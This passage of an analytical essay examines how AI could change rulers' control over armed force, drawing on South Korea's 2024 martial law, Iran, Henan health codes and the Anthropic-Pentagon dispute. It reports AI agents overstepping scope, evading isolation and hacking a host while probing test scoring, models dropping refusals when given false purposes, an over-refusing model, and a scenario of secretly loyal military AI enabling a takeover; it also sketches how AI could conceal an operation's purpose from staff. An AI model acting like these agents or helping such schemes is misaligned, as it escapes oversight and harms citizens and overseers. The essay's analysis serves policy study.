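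Colonel Cho Sung-hyun's case is harder to judge. Won praises him for telling his troops to wait on the far side of Seogang Bridge despite orders to bring out the lawmakers. One special prosecutor agreed that his conduct was passive or amounted to refusal, and did not charge him. A second team indicted him in August 2026. The Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge* reports the team's allegation that he sent the troops towards the Assembly with batons and did not promptly withdraw them when ordered to remove lawmakers. His lawyers say he thought the deployment was an unannounced counter-terrorism drill and held the troops at the bridge to avoid a confrontation. Herald Business' *Cho Seong-hyeon faces insurrection charges for relaying order to deploy troops* describes evidence that he told the waiting units to leave their firearms in the vehicles and take batons, which could support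 either side's account.

Outsiders may therefore be unable to tell deliberate delay from slow obedience, even after two investigations. That ambiguity protects an officer from a ruler who wins, but much less from the courts if the ruler loses. Heavy sentences for the losing side give future commanders even more reason to guess correctly who will win.

Presidential security forces still obeyed Yoon weeks after his impeachment, when he used them to resist arrest. Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026) reports that this was one of the offences for which the court upheld a seven-year sentence in July 2026. A few loyal guards were enough to delay an arrest but not to run the country. Yoon has also appealed against a life sentence for leading the insurrection. The Seoul High Court is due to rule on 26 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Seoul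 High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal* (2026), so some of the findings about his orders could still change.

### Iran, January 2026

In Iran, enough people carried out the orders to keep the regime in power. After the "Women, Life, Freedom" protests, which began in 2022, the government installed AI street cameras to detect women who broke the rules on covering their hair. Anastasopoulos and Lian report that women kept defying the rules. In January 2026, millions of people joined protests in all 31 provinces, the largest since 1979. The regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign Shia militias. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the death toll "may have exceeded thirty thousand", which is best read as a high estimate, not a count.

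A camera that can identify one woman with her hair uncovered is of little use against a crowd of a hundred thousand, because the police already know that everyone there is defying them. Against a crowd that size, the regime depended on people who were willing to shoot.

The use of foreign militias fits the coordination model. Foreign fighters are less likely to have relatives in the crowd, and may have nowhere to go if the regime that hired them falls. If six of the ten units will shoot regardless of what the others do, each of the other four can count on those six to shoot and has reason to join in. The model doesn't show that this happened in Iran. A successful crackdown shows that enough units obeyed, but some may have refused or hung back.

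The two countries differed in too many ways for the comparison to isolate a cause. South Korea's legislature could overrule the president within hours, and its soldiers had grown up in a democracy. Iran's rulers were fighting to keep power they already held. Still, Iran is strong evidence that the willingness to use violence remained necessary despite surveillance.

### Catching refusal sooner

Much of the resistance in Seoul worked because superiors did not notice it, or could not be sure of it, for an hour or two. Live vehicle tracking would have shown them that troops had stopped at a bridge. A tasking system like the one in Xinjiang could have shown within minutes that the police chief had not passed on the arrest order. The defence minister could then have called him, or sent the order straight to his deputies.

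In the ten-unit example, the ruling group can survive three refusals but not four. If it learns of the third within ten minutes, it can cut off that unit's radio and replace its commander before a fourth unit hears about the refusal. Early detection would therefore help a ruling group stop news of a refusal from spreading, even if the group never punished anyone.

The group would still have to interpret what it saw. Lee's subordinates told him they could hardly get into the Assembly, and with thousands of people at the gates this was a believable excuse. A map showing that the soldiers weren't moving would not have disproved it. Language models could compare the excuse with radio traffic and video, but an officer determined to avoid carrying out the order can make sure the video shows a crowd in his way.

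The map would also show the staff who watch it when a crackdown is failing. A clerk at headquarters who sees that six of the ten units have stopped moving knows this before almost anyone else, and he can tell a friend in a unit that is still moving. The ruling group could restrict the map to a few trusted people, but those few would then have to deal with ten wavering units on their own.

Anastasopoulos and Lian use the term "panopticon bluff" for a government's habit of encouraging people to believe that its surveillance misses nothing. The bluff should work on soldiers as well as citizens, but it would also fail in the same way once a battalion saw a neighbouring one ignore an order without consequences. Anastasopoulos and Lian cite research in which people became less willing to defer to an algorithm after watching it make mistakes.

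### Hiding what the work is for

People can only refuse an order on principle if they understand what it is for. A system that assigns tasks could divide a pharmacist's arrest into a dozen routine jobs. One clerk would confirm an address, another would reserve a van, and a council worker would close the street for repairs. Because none of them would know about the arrest, they would have no reason to object and nothing to leak.

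Governments have long hidden their plans from subordinates, but doing so takes effort. Somebody has to know the whole plan, invent a reason for each job and answer awkward questions without contradicting what colleagues have said. A language model could do much of that work. Colonel Kim held up the helicopters because nobody gave him a clear account of their purpose. If a system had prepared a plausible story about an exercise, he might have let them through at the first request. Colonel Cho's defence, if true, shows how far an officer can go while he believes he is taking part in a drill.

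This method works best before an operation becomes public. After Yoon announced martial law on television at 22:27, anyone could work out why a helicopter might be heading for the Assembly. The method also works less well when repeated. If a shopkeeper disappears each time the council closes a street at night, the road crew will eventually notice. Even if the clerks know little, the officers who put the pharmacist in the van can't avoid knowing what they are doing.

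### Replacing people

Won describes the resistance of seven named people. Only two of them led troops in the field, two were senior officials in the police and the intelligence service, and three approved flights or gave legal advice. An AI agent could take over work like that of the last three long before a robot could replace a paratrooper.

If software had approved the helicopters at 22:46, they might have reached the Assembly at about 23:00 instead of 23:40, giving the soldiers two hours before the vote instead of 82 minutes. We can't know whether that would have changed the result, because the soldiers who arrived were reluctant to use force. Software that required a stated purpose for every flight would also have turned the helicopters away, until someone with the authority to change that rule did so.

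Replacing a legal adviser can also take away a commander's legal grounds for refusing an order. Ryu's report kept her corps at its base by giving its commander a written reason not to send anyone. A commander who wants to stay out of a dangerous operation may be grateful for such a reason. If an AI system wrote the legal opinion and found the order lawful, he would have to disobey without a legal justification.

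The most extreme possibility is replacing soldiers with robots. Davidson argues that American soldiers strongly oppose breaking the law and expect their colleagues to feel the same, so a president planning to seize power could expect little help from them. Robots that could do everything a soldier does would remove that obstacle, and he thinks current law might allow the government to program them simply to obey the president. As of late 2026, this remains a forecast that depends on much more capable machines.

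Drones are best suited to watching people and attacking them from a distance. To arrest a man at home, someone has to get into his flat, work out which of two brothers he is, restrain him without killing him and take him down the stairs. Someone must then guard and feed him for months. People still do this work, and they also transport, arm, charge and repair the drones. Machines therefore seem likely to replace the people who shoot into crowds sooner than the people who run prisons, and a ruling group that relied on machines might find killing its opponents easier than detaining them.

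The group could affect everyone in its force by automating only part of it. Suppose some of the ten units are machines that always obey, while each human unit still obeys only if it expects six others to.

| Machine units | Can all the human units refuse together? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | Each counts no other unit that will obey |
| 3 | Yes | Each counts only the three machine units |
| 5 | Yes | Each counts only the five machine units |
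| 6 | No | Each counts six machine units, so it obeys |

General refusal remains possible with up to five machine units, but a sixth makes it impossible. The machines do not have to work well, as long as the human commanders believe they will. Commanders who refuse on principle would still refuse, but they could no longer expect the others to join them.

This arrangement has its own weakness, because the machine units depend on technicians. Suppose technicians at three bases maintain the six machine units, two at each base, and the technicians at two of the bases stop work. Only two machine units can then act. Each of the four human units can expect at most five others to act, so all four refuse. A few dozen technicians would have as much influence over the outcome as several battalions, and they would have the same reasons to guess what everyone else was going to do.

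For a seizure of power, Davidson thinks far fewer loyal machines might be enough. If a tenth of the military's AI systems were secretly loyal to the plotters, and the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis, that tenth could present everyone else with a takeover that had already happened. Singh makes the same argument about officers. It applies best to capturing a capital in one night, because a tenth of the force could not go on to make arrests in 200 towns while the other nine-tenths stood idle.

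### Machines that do not do as they are told

So far the machines in these examples have obeyed every order. In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, the legal scholar Scott Veitch (2025) doubts that an authoritarian government could rely on such obedience. He argues that these governments keep order by frightening people and by inspiring loyalty and sacrifice, and that neither method works on software. No court can imprison an AI agent. It can imitate devotion to the party, but he writes that "'machine loyalty' will, in human terms, be no loyalty at all". He expects autonomous AI to make authoritarian states less secure in the long run.

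Veitch is right that threats are useless in the inspection condition, because a penalty means nothing to a system that cannot suffer it. But a ruling group needs its machines to do what it intends reliably, including in situations nobody has tested, and they can do that without being loyal in the human sense. Veitch argues from the nature of law and punishment and does not measure how often AI systems fail to do what is intended.

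An incident in July 2026 provides some evidence on that point. AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). It describes about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another but exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring worked.

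OpenAI later shelved the October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

In both cases the agents went further than their developers wanted, which is closer to what the NKVD's regional chiefs did when they asked Moscow for bigger quotas than to a soldier refusing to fire on a crowd. A ruling group might tolerate some excess, but it could be disastrous if a system broke into a foreign embassy it was only meant to watch. The incident in July is also a problem for any plan to keep units from coordinating, because the agents communicated even though their developers had meant to isolate them.

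Both cases come from tests at one company, so they are weak evidence of how often an AI system in a police headquarters would overstep its orders. A ruling group in a hurry also might not share OpenAI's reasons for holding a model back. For repetitive work with a narrow set of possible actions, such as matching number plates or forwarding arrest orders, software may well carry out orders more consistently than any human staff. The risk that a system does something unexpected grows with its freedom to choose its own methods, and AI agents would need a good deal of that freedom to replace officers who use their judgement.

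If one human unit disobeys a ruler, the next may still obey, but machine units that run the same model could all make the same mistake at once, like Rozenshtein's cognitive proxy. The ruling group could not frighten the machines into obeying. It would need engineers to fix them, and the engineers could refuse, delay or tell a journalist.

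## Who can give these systems orders, and who can block them

In June 2022, customers of several small banks in the Chinese province of Henan set out for its capital, Zhengzhou, to protest against the banks' block on withdrawals. As they travelled, the Covid health codes on their phones turned from green to red. The red codes kept some out of the city and restricted the movements of those already there. Zhang's *China officials who abused health codes to stop bank protests punished* puts the number affected at more than 1,000, while Reuters' *Chinese officials punished for changing health codes of bank depositors* (2022) refers to thousands.

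Sixth Tone reported that the city's disciplinary authorities found two officials had decided on the red codes "without authorization" and ordered three others to carry out the decision. One of the three ran the local party committee's department for "stability maintenance", the official term for preventing unrest. Another worked at the city's Big Data Bureau.

Those five people used health codes that already existed to control an epidemic, and turning them against the depositors took far less effort than putting police on every road into the city. A government that sets up a system like this gives some of its power to everyone whose account can change a record. However, the finding that nobody higher up was involved comes from authorities in the same city, who had a reason to keep the blame from reaching anyone more senior.

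The investigation began after depositors complained online and to journalists, according to China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal*. The depositors could see that their codes had turned red. If the officials had quietly added them to a police watchlist instead, they might never have known. Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022) reports that more depositors found their codes red in early July, after the punishments, and that many codes turned green as soon as their owners called a city hotline.

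### Accounts and administrators

Access rights determine what each user of a system can do. In the invented country, a station commander's account might let him read the pharmacist's file. A regional chief's account might also let him add names to the watchlist, while only headquarters could issue an arrest order. If the five people in the capital worry that regional chiefs will misuse the watchlist, as officials did with health codes in Henan, they can take away the chiefs' right to edit it. The chiefs would then have to ask headquarters to correct every wrong address, and headquarters would need staff or software to handle the requests.

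The system's administrator, who sets these permissions, can do more than any regional chief. She can let a friend's account issue arrest orders, delete the pharmacist from the list, or lock all five rulers out on the night of a crackdown. The rulers can guard against this by splitting her powers between two administrators who watch each other. They can also threaten or replace her, but her successor would have to be both loyal and able to run the system, and her knowledge of how it breaks is harder to hand over than her passwords.

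Officials and administrators work for the state, so it can dismiss or prosecute them. Private companies often supply the software, and in 2026 one refused the US government's terms.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, an AI model developed by the American company Anthropic, since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms allowed the military to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans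 and lethal autonomous warfare.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake might do. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that lawmakers did not have in mind when they wrote the existing law. If he is right, a government could keep to "all lawful uses" and still watch its citizens on a scale that no legislature had approved.

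The Pentagon's case was about who decides how the military uses AI. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and said that the fate of the armed forces was not a matter for "unelected tech executives". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses leaves the military uncertain about a system it depends on. The Pentagon also denied wanting the uses Anthropic had ruled out. A spokesman quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* said it had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the restrictions would have had little practical effect, and the Pentagon was presumably objecting to a supplier's power to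 set them.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that keeps a company out of military contracts, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for some, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning one of his under secretaries wrote in an email to Amodei about the draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

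Hegseth had relied on two different laws, and the courts reached opposite results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation, along with Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, but accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

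Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains the difference. The law in Judge Lin's case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", whereas the law in the Washington case covers interference by "any person". The appeals court's majority held that a supplier could be a risk under that wording without intending harm. The dissenting judge thought this law also required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

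On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a supporting brief in which 17 former officials warned that no company could keep its safety commitments if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" might bring a designation. On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided when Morse wrote on 20 November. Until it acts, the Pentagon can keep excluding Claude from its contracts.

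### What a supplier can stop

Even if the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's two restrictions, Anthropic could not have enforced them by technical means. It cannot see what military users ask Claude, and it cannot alter or switch off a model after delivery. The Pentagon first suggested that Anthropic might have a "backdoor" into deployed models, but dropped that claim in court. Anthropic would probably have learned of a breach only if somebody told it. It could then have sued or refused to supply the next model, but the model already delivered would have kept working. Losing the next model matters more the faster models improve.

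The Pentagon could also turn to other companies. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had "many other vendors" who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced a deal within hours of the break. But OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts have similar limits, ruling out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In a leaked memo, Amodei reportedly dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". How much they restrain the Pentagon depends on how the contract defines those uses and who checks compliance, but outsiders don't know either of these things.

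A ruling group is more likely to get an abusive request accepted if it can ask more suppliers. Suppose each supplier has a 20 per cent chance of agreeing, independently of the others. The group needs only one to agree, so with five suppliers its chance of success rises to 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent.

If a state uses several suppliers, no single company can extort the government or build a secret loyalty into every system the state uses. Models from different developers are also less likely to make the same mistake at the same time. But using several suppliers restrains the government itself only if an action needs approval from two separately built systems. If the government can use whichever system will carry out an order, having more suppliers makes abuse easier.

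### Rules trained into the model

A developer can also train a model to refuse certain requests, and that training stays with the model wherever it runs, including on networks the developer can't see. Developers write down how they want their models to behave and train them to match. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, and OpenAI calls its equivalent the Model Spec. The constitution Anthropic published on 21 January 2026 has 84 pages and about 23,000 words, according to UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO's Technological Adolescence*.

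Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* argues that such documents should cover work for governments, and that models should at least refuse to help stage a coup against a civilian government. It admits that the line is hard to draw. A model can easily recognise a request to plan a coup, but the problem is harder to detect in a duty roster that happens to put the most loyal officers outside parliament on the night of a vote. The model would have to refuse some rosters to be a safeguard, but the police could not use it if it refused them all.

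One proposal, called law-following AI, is for developers to train government systems to refuse instructions that break the law. In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) explain that this would replace the reasons human officials have to refuse such instructions. US law protects officials from punishment at work if they refuse to break the law, a later president's prosecutors may charge them if they break it, and they have their own moral commitments. Software has none of these reasons, and O'Keefe and colleagues expect developers to optimise it for obedience unless the law requires otherwise.

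Forethought lists questions the proposal leaves open, including which laws a system should follow and how it should judge whether an action would break them. If the government's lawyers supply the answers, they can make an abusive order lawful on paper. O'Keefe and colleagues raise this worry about the US Office of Legal Counsel, which issues legal opinions for the executive branch. A ruler may also be able to change the rules. Ezhov's 1937 order, for example, dispensed with prosecutors' consent, and a system that accepted the order as law would have helped carry it out.

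The appeals court's ruling could discourage developers from building in refusals. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court thought it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Judge Gregory Katsas warned of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and making military operations fail. The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, apparently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version. Anthropic later resolved the problem. A model that wrongly refuses a lawful order in battle could indeed get soldiers killed. But by the same reasoning, a rule against helping with coups might also count as a risk.

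Tests so far give little reason to rely on refusals. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* describes a November 2026 study by the evaluation firm Vals AI, which asked models to mark military targets in computer-generated battlefield scenes. Most did so. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked at least one target in 71 per cent of responses. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 36 per cent of responses to plain requests, but in 82 per cent when the researchers gave a false purpose for the exercise. No automated filter intervened.

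In a separate test on satellite images, the rate for Anthropic's Opus models rose from 6 to 92 per cent in a year, while that for xAI's Grok fell from 44 to 13 per cent. The researchers link Anthropic's increase to the January constitution, which they say dropped an earlier emphasis on peacefulness. The constitution may be the cause, but developers change many things between models. Anthropic called the results "not acceptable" and said it was building more safeguards.

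Picking targets in a war can be lawful, so the study does not show whether these models would help a government arrest its opponents. Hussain's test of ChatGPT came closer to answering that question, and the chatbot helped with most of the surveillance requests. Neither study tested whether a model would help someone seize power. Still, if a model stops refusing when someone lies about a task's purpose, its refusals offer weak protection against a government, which can lie about every task it sends.

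### Open-weight models and data centres

A ruling group can escape a supplier's conditions by using an open-weight model. Weights are the numbers set during a model's training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model on their own computers and train it further so that it stops refusing requests. The developer cannot take the copy back or see how the group uses it. The Chinese covert campaign teams in OpenAI's account had reportedly already tried running models themselves. The best open-weight models may trail the best closed ones, but a weaker model is enough to sort arrest requests.

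Whoever operates the data centre that runs these systems can close the ruling group's account or cut the power. The group can respond by buying its own machines or by sending soldiers to the building, although soldiers cannot keep it running without the technicians. How much an operator's refusal matters depends on the task. The headquarters filter that answers 10,000 questions a day could probably run on a few servers in a ministry basement. Analysing live video from every street camera in 200 towns would take far more computing, so the group would find it harder to do without a commercial operator.

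O'Keefe and colleagues argue that it is easier to centralise control of data centres and model weights than of human skill, which is spread across many people. On that view, a data-centre operator who refuses to cooperate has more influence than any single official, but a ruler who wins over a handful of operators gains the equivalent of thousands of officials.

### Requiring several people to approve

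A state can also require several people to approve a dangerous order. Forethought suggests this for autonomous weapons, together with a limit on how much autonomous force any one person may command. Suppose that an order for mass arrests needs the approval of keyholders, and that each would independently approve an abusive order with a probability of 20 per cent. A single keyholder passes it 20 per cent of the time. If three of five must approve, the probability is

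10(0.2)³(0.8)² + 5(0.2)⁴(0.8) + (0.2)⁵ = 5.8 per cent.

Requiring three of five keyholders to approve an order blocks few legitimate ones. If each keyholder independently approves 90 per cent of legitimate orders, 99 per cent of those orders will pass. Requiring all five to approve would stop nearly every abusive order, but only 59 per cent of legitimate orders would pass.

The protection depends on who chooses the keyholders. The table assumes that the leader's appointees always approve and the others approve an abusive order 20 per cent of the time.

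| Keyholders appointed by the leader | Chance that three of five approve |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.8% |
| 1 | 18% |
| 2 | 49% |
| 3 or more | 100% |

A leader who appoints all five keyholders can expect them to approve whatever he asks for, and their signatures make the order look legitimate. Requiring approval from three of the five can even be a weaker check than having one keyholder. If each appointee independently has a 5 per cent chance of refusing an abusive order, a single keyholder would stop one such order in 20. The three-of-five rule would stop only about one in 860, because at least three appointees would have to refuse.

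Independently appointed keyholders can fail too. If all five rely on the same AI-written briefing, it may persuade all of them or none, which returns the chance of an abusive order passing to 20 per cent. The leader can also repeat the request. If the keyholders decide afresh each time, an order with a 5.8 per cent chance of passing on one attempt has a 45 per cent chance of passing at least once in ten. A sensible rule would therefore limit repeat requests. It would also prevent the administrator from changing "three of five" to "one of five" on her own, since otherwise the leader would need only her cooperation.

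### Courts and legislatures

A court can forbid an action even if the keyholders approved it, and Judge Lin's ruling shows that a court can overrule a president in a dispute about AI. But her judgment came almost six months after the designation. In April the appeals court had refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court was reluctant to manage how the military obtained AI "during an active military conflict".

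A tasking system could send an arrest order to 200 stations in a second. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that automated action may be over before a judge can stop it, leaving victims to seek remedies afterwards. Victims may not know whom to sue, because an AI system that breaks into a politician's email need not disclose that it works for the state. A ruling group could also ignore the court, or wait until it has appointed friendlier judges.

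A legislature, unlike a supplier, can set the same limits for all suppliers. If a law banned AI-enabled mass surveillance of citizens, the Pentagon could not avoid the ban by changing vendors. The law would also address Hegseth's complaint about unelected executives. Forethought points out that the main US rules on autonomous weapons are currently in a Defense Department directive, which the department could rescind at any time. Congress has to pass bills for the military and the intelligence agencies every year, and could add limits to those bills. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses.

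A leader has less to fear from a legislature their party controls. O'Keefe and colleagues think Congress struggles to defend its powers in any case, because its members act more for their parties than for the institution. They ask whether Congress could attach conditions to what the government buys, for instance by approving each AI system for a particular function. Members would need to know what the system does, but military and intelligence agencies keep much of their work secret.

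### Who reads the logs

An audit log records who gave a system an instruction, when, and what the system did. Forethought proposes that US law require comprehensive logs of the government's AI use, and that software flag suspicious entries to a court or a congressional committee. AI systems are in some ways easier to audit than officials, because they produce records as they work, while officials can agree on something in conversation without leaving a record. Logs might also make up for some of the leaks that automation would prevent. O'Keefe and colleagues note that the public learned of the abuses at Abu Ghraib, the US-run prison in Iraq, because people inside the government spoke up, but they expect developers to build government AI systems to keep secrets.

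But a log is useful to whoever can read it. With a record of every code change, the national government could have identified the five officials in Henan within minutes. In the invented country, the five rulers could use the same kind of record to find the clerk who took the pharmacist off the list. By default, logging strengthens the centre's control over its units. It restrains the ruling group only if someone outside the group has a copy, understands it and has the power to act on it.

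Outsiders rarely have records of how these systems are used. According to Forethought, government contracts often require AI companies to keep no data. The military version of Claude records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores. Legislators could demand access to such records, but a ruling group could reply that they are classified. A court or committee with its own security-cleared technical staff could better dispute this.

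A leader is more likely to weaken safeguards gradually than to abolish them all at once. He might exempt urgent operations from logging one year, move a contract to a less demanding supplier the next, and then replace two keyholders when they retire. Each change has an innocent explanation, yet in the table the two appointments alone raise the chance of an abusive order being approved from 5.8 to 49 per cent. If the approval rule is a setting in a classified system, judges, legislators and army officers may not learn that it has changed until arrests begin. A law requiring the leader to announce each appointment would give them time to object before he makes a third.

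## What the telegraph, telephone and radio did for central control of force

Long before AI, rulers had machines that let them bypass their own officials when giving orders. In his closing statement on 31 August 1946 to the Nuremberg tribunal trying Germany's surviving leaders, Albert Speer, Hitler's former armaments minister, claimed that the telephone, the teletype (a typewriter that sent text over a wire) and the radio had let commands reach the lowest ranks directly, and that the recipients carried them out uncritically. If he was right, the five people in the invented country hardly need AI, because they can already give orders directly to the lowest ranks by telephone.

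Speer had reasons to say this. The tribunal was about to decide whether to hang him, largely for his part in using forced labour. If technology had turned Germans into uncritical recipients of orders, they were less to blame for what they had done, and so was he. The argument therefore served as a defence, although the Robert H. Jackson Center's *Speer's Final Statement*, which introduces film of the speech, says he did not utter a word in his own defence. He was sentenced to twenty years in prison. In a sworn statement of 1977, which appears in Jewish Virtual Library's *The Nuremberg Trials*, he said his main guilt was approving of the persecution and murder of Jews, which concerns what he was willing to accept rather than how orders reached him.

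Speer's evidence earlier in the trial also fits the claim badly. Famous Trials' *Cross-Examination of Albert Speer* records him agreeing that the regime used concentration camps as a menace to keep order. Where people obeyed out of fear of the camps, the teletype was not the cause. Harvard Law School Library's *Transcript for IMT* includes testimony of 20 June 1946, apparently also Speer's, that the men around Hitler saw themselves either as receivers of orders or as experts. Those men met Hitler in person and needed no machine to make them uncritical. Speer also told the tribunal that he had obstructed Hitler's March 1945 order to destroy Germany's industry and bridges. He probably exaggerated how much he did, but obstructing the order at all meant he had not received it uncritically.

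None of this makes the claim false. A self-serving witness can still be right about telephones.

### What each technology changed

Before the telegraph, a king could already order arrests across a whole country by sending messengers on horseback. In September 1307 Philip IV of France sent his officials sealed instructions to arrest the Knights Templar, a wealthy military order, at dawn on 13 October. The officials did so throughout the kingdom, and few of the knights escaped. Philip had a month to prepare, and the Templars stayed where they were. If they had moved during that month, he could not have changed the plan in time.

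States could direct force at a distance before electrical communication. The telegraph, telephone and radio let them change an order after sending it and learn what had happened while there was still time to respond. Each technology did this for different steps in directing force.

| Technology | Steps it changed most | What it could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Telegraph | Units report, the centre assigns tasks and checks results | Carry much detail cheaply |
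| Telephone | The same steps, and the centre can question a commander before it decides | Reach many people separately at once |
| Teletype | The centre assigns tasks, with the same written order going to many offices | Make sure that anyone acts on the order |
| Two-way radio | Units report and receive tasks while they are moving | Keep opponents from listening, unless the users encrypt it |
| Broadcast radio | Units act, because every soldier can hear the ruler | Carry replies, or tell different units different things |
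| Group messaging | Units report and receive tasks together | Read the replies and decide what to do about them |

Speer's phrase about commands reaching the lowest ranks directly conflates two of these. Suppose the five people split the job of telephoning the police commander in each of the invented country's 200 towns, and each call takes five minutes. They can finish in three hours and twenty minutes. Telephoning all 100,000 officers instead would take each of the five 1,667 hours, or 167 ten-hour days. A radio broadcast reaches all the officers in five minutes, but it gives them all the same instruction, and none of them can reply, for example, that the pharmacist has moved.

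In practice, rulers telephoned their commanders, who passed the orders on. Rulers spoke directly to the lowest ranks only with messages that suited all of them, such as an appeal for loyalty.

### The telegraph in India and the Ottoman Empire

On 11 May 1857, Indian soldiers who had mutinied against the British East India Company entered Delhi. The city's telegraph office sent a warning north before the line went dead. Two days later, British officers in Lahore disarmed Indian regiments they feared would join the revolt.

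In Lahore, faster reporting clearly changed what an armed force could do, but the case is a poor example of central control because the officials there made the decision themselves. London had no telegraph line to India and did not learn of the mutiny until late June. The telegraph helped the empire by passing information between local officials who had the authority to act on it.

By 1870 telegraph cables linked India to Britain, and a message could arrive within hours. Previously, a minister in London could only approve or condemn the decisions of the viceroy, who governed India on Britain's behalf, weeks after they were made. Now the minister could give the viceroy instructions in advance, which moved some decisions to London. But he still depended on the viceroy's staff to describe events, in a message short enough to be worth the price of sending.

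The Ottoman Empire built its first telegraph lines during the Crimean War of the 1850s. Sultan Abdülhamid II, who reigned from 1876 to 1909, used the network to keep control of provincial governors and receive reports from informers. His opponents used it too. In July 1908 army officers in Macedonia rebelled, and telegrams poured into the palace demanding that he restore the constitution he had suspended thirty years earlier. He gave way within days. One of the movement's organisers, Talat, was a postal official who had started as a telegraph clerk.

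Seven years later, Talat was interior minister and used the telegraph to direct the deportation of the empire's Armenians, in which hundreds of thousands of people died. His ministry sent governors coded telegrams, demanded figures from them and followed up with further instructions. Some governors objected. Mehmed Celal obstructed the deportations in Aleppo and then in Konya, and the government removed him from both posts. It also removed Mazhar Bey, the governor of Ankara, who refused to carry out the deportations.

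The telegraph changed three of the five steps here. Governors reported within hours, and the ministry could assign tasks province by province and quickly find out which governors were stalling. That made it much easier to replace a reluctant governor before others followed his example. But the ministry still needed people willing to carry out its orders. Talat's party had men who would take the governors' jobs, and gendarmes and armed bands to do the killing.

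### Stalin's telegrams and Hitler's telephone

The Soviet arrest quotas of 1937 show how the telegraph helped Moscow control officials who wanted to go further than they had been told. Stalin's five-day deadline for lists of enemies would have been unworkable by post, because a train from Vladivostok took more than a week to reach Moscow. Regional chiefs could also use the telegraph to ask for a higher quota, get an answer and ask again while the operation was running.

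A chief who had to send letters would have had fewer chances to bid. Faster messages therefore probably helped the killing to grow, by connecting Moscow to competing officials rather than by making those officials simply carry out orders. Faster messages also let Stalin end the killing quickly in November 1938.

The best evidence for Speer's claim comes from Germany. On 20 July 1944, officers led by Claus von Stauffenberg tried to kill Hitler with a bomb. Their colleagues in Berlin then announced over the army's teletypes that Hitler was dead and ordered commanders across occupied Europe to take control. The order came through the usual channel and looked like any other, and troops in Paris obeyed it, arresting more than a thousand members of the SS and the security police.

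But Hitler had survived, and the plotters failed to cut off his headquarters, which sent counter-orders over the same networks. In Berlin, Major Otto Remer had sealed off the government quarter on the plotters' instructions. Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, put him through to Hitler by telephone. Remer recognised the voice, accepted an order to crush the revolt and turned his battalion against the plotters.

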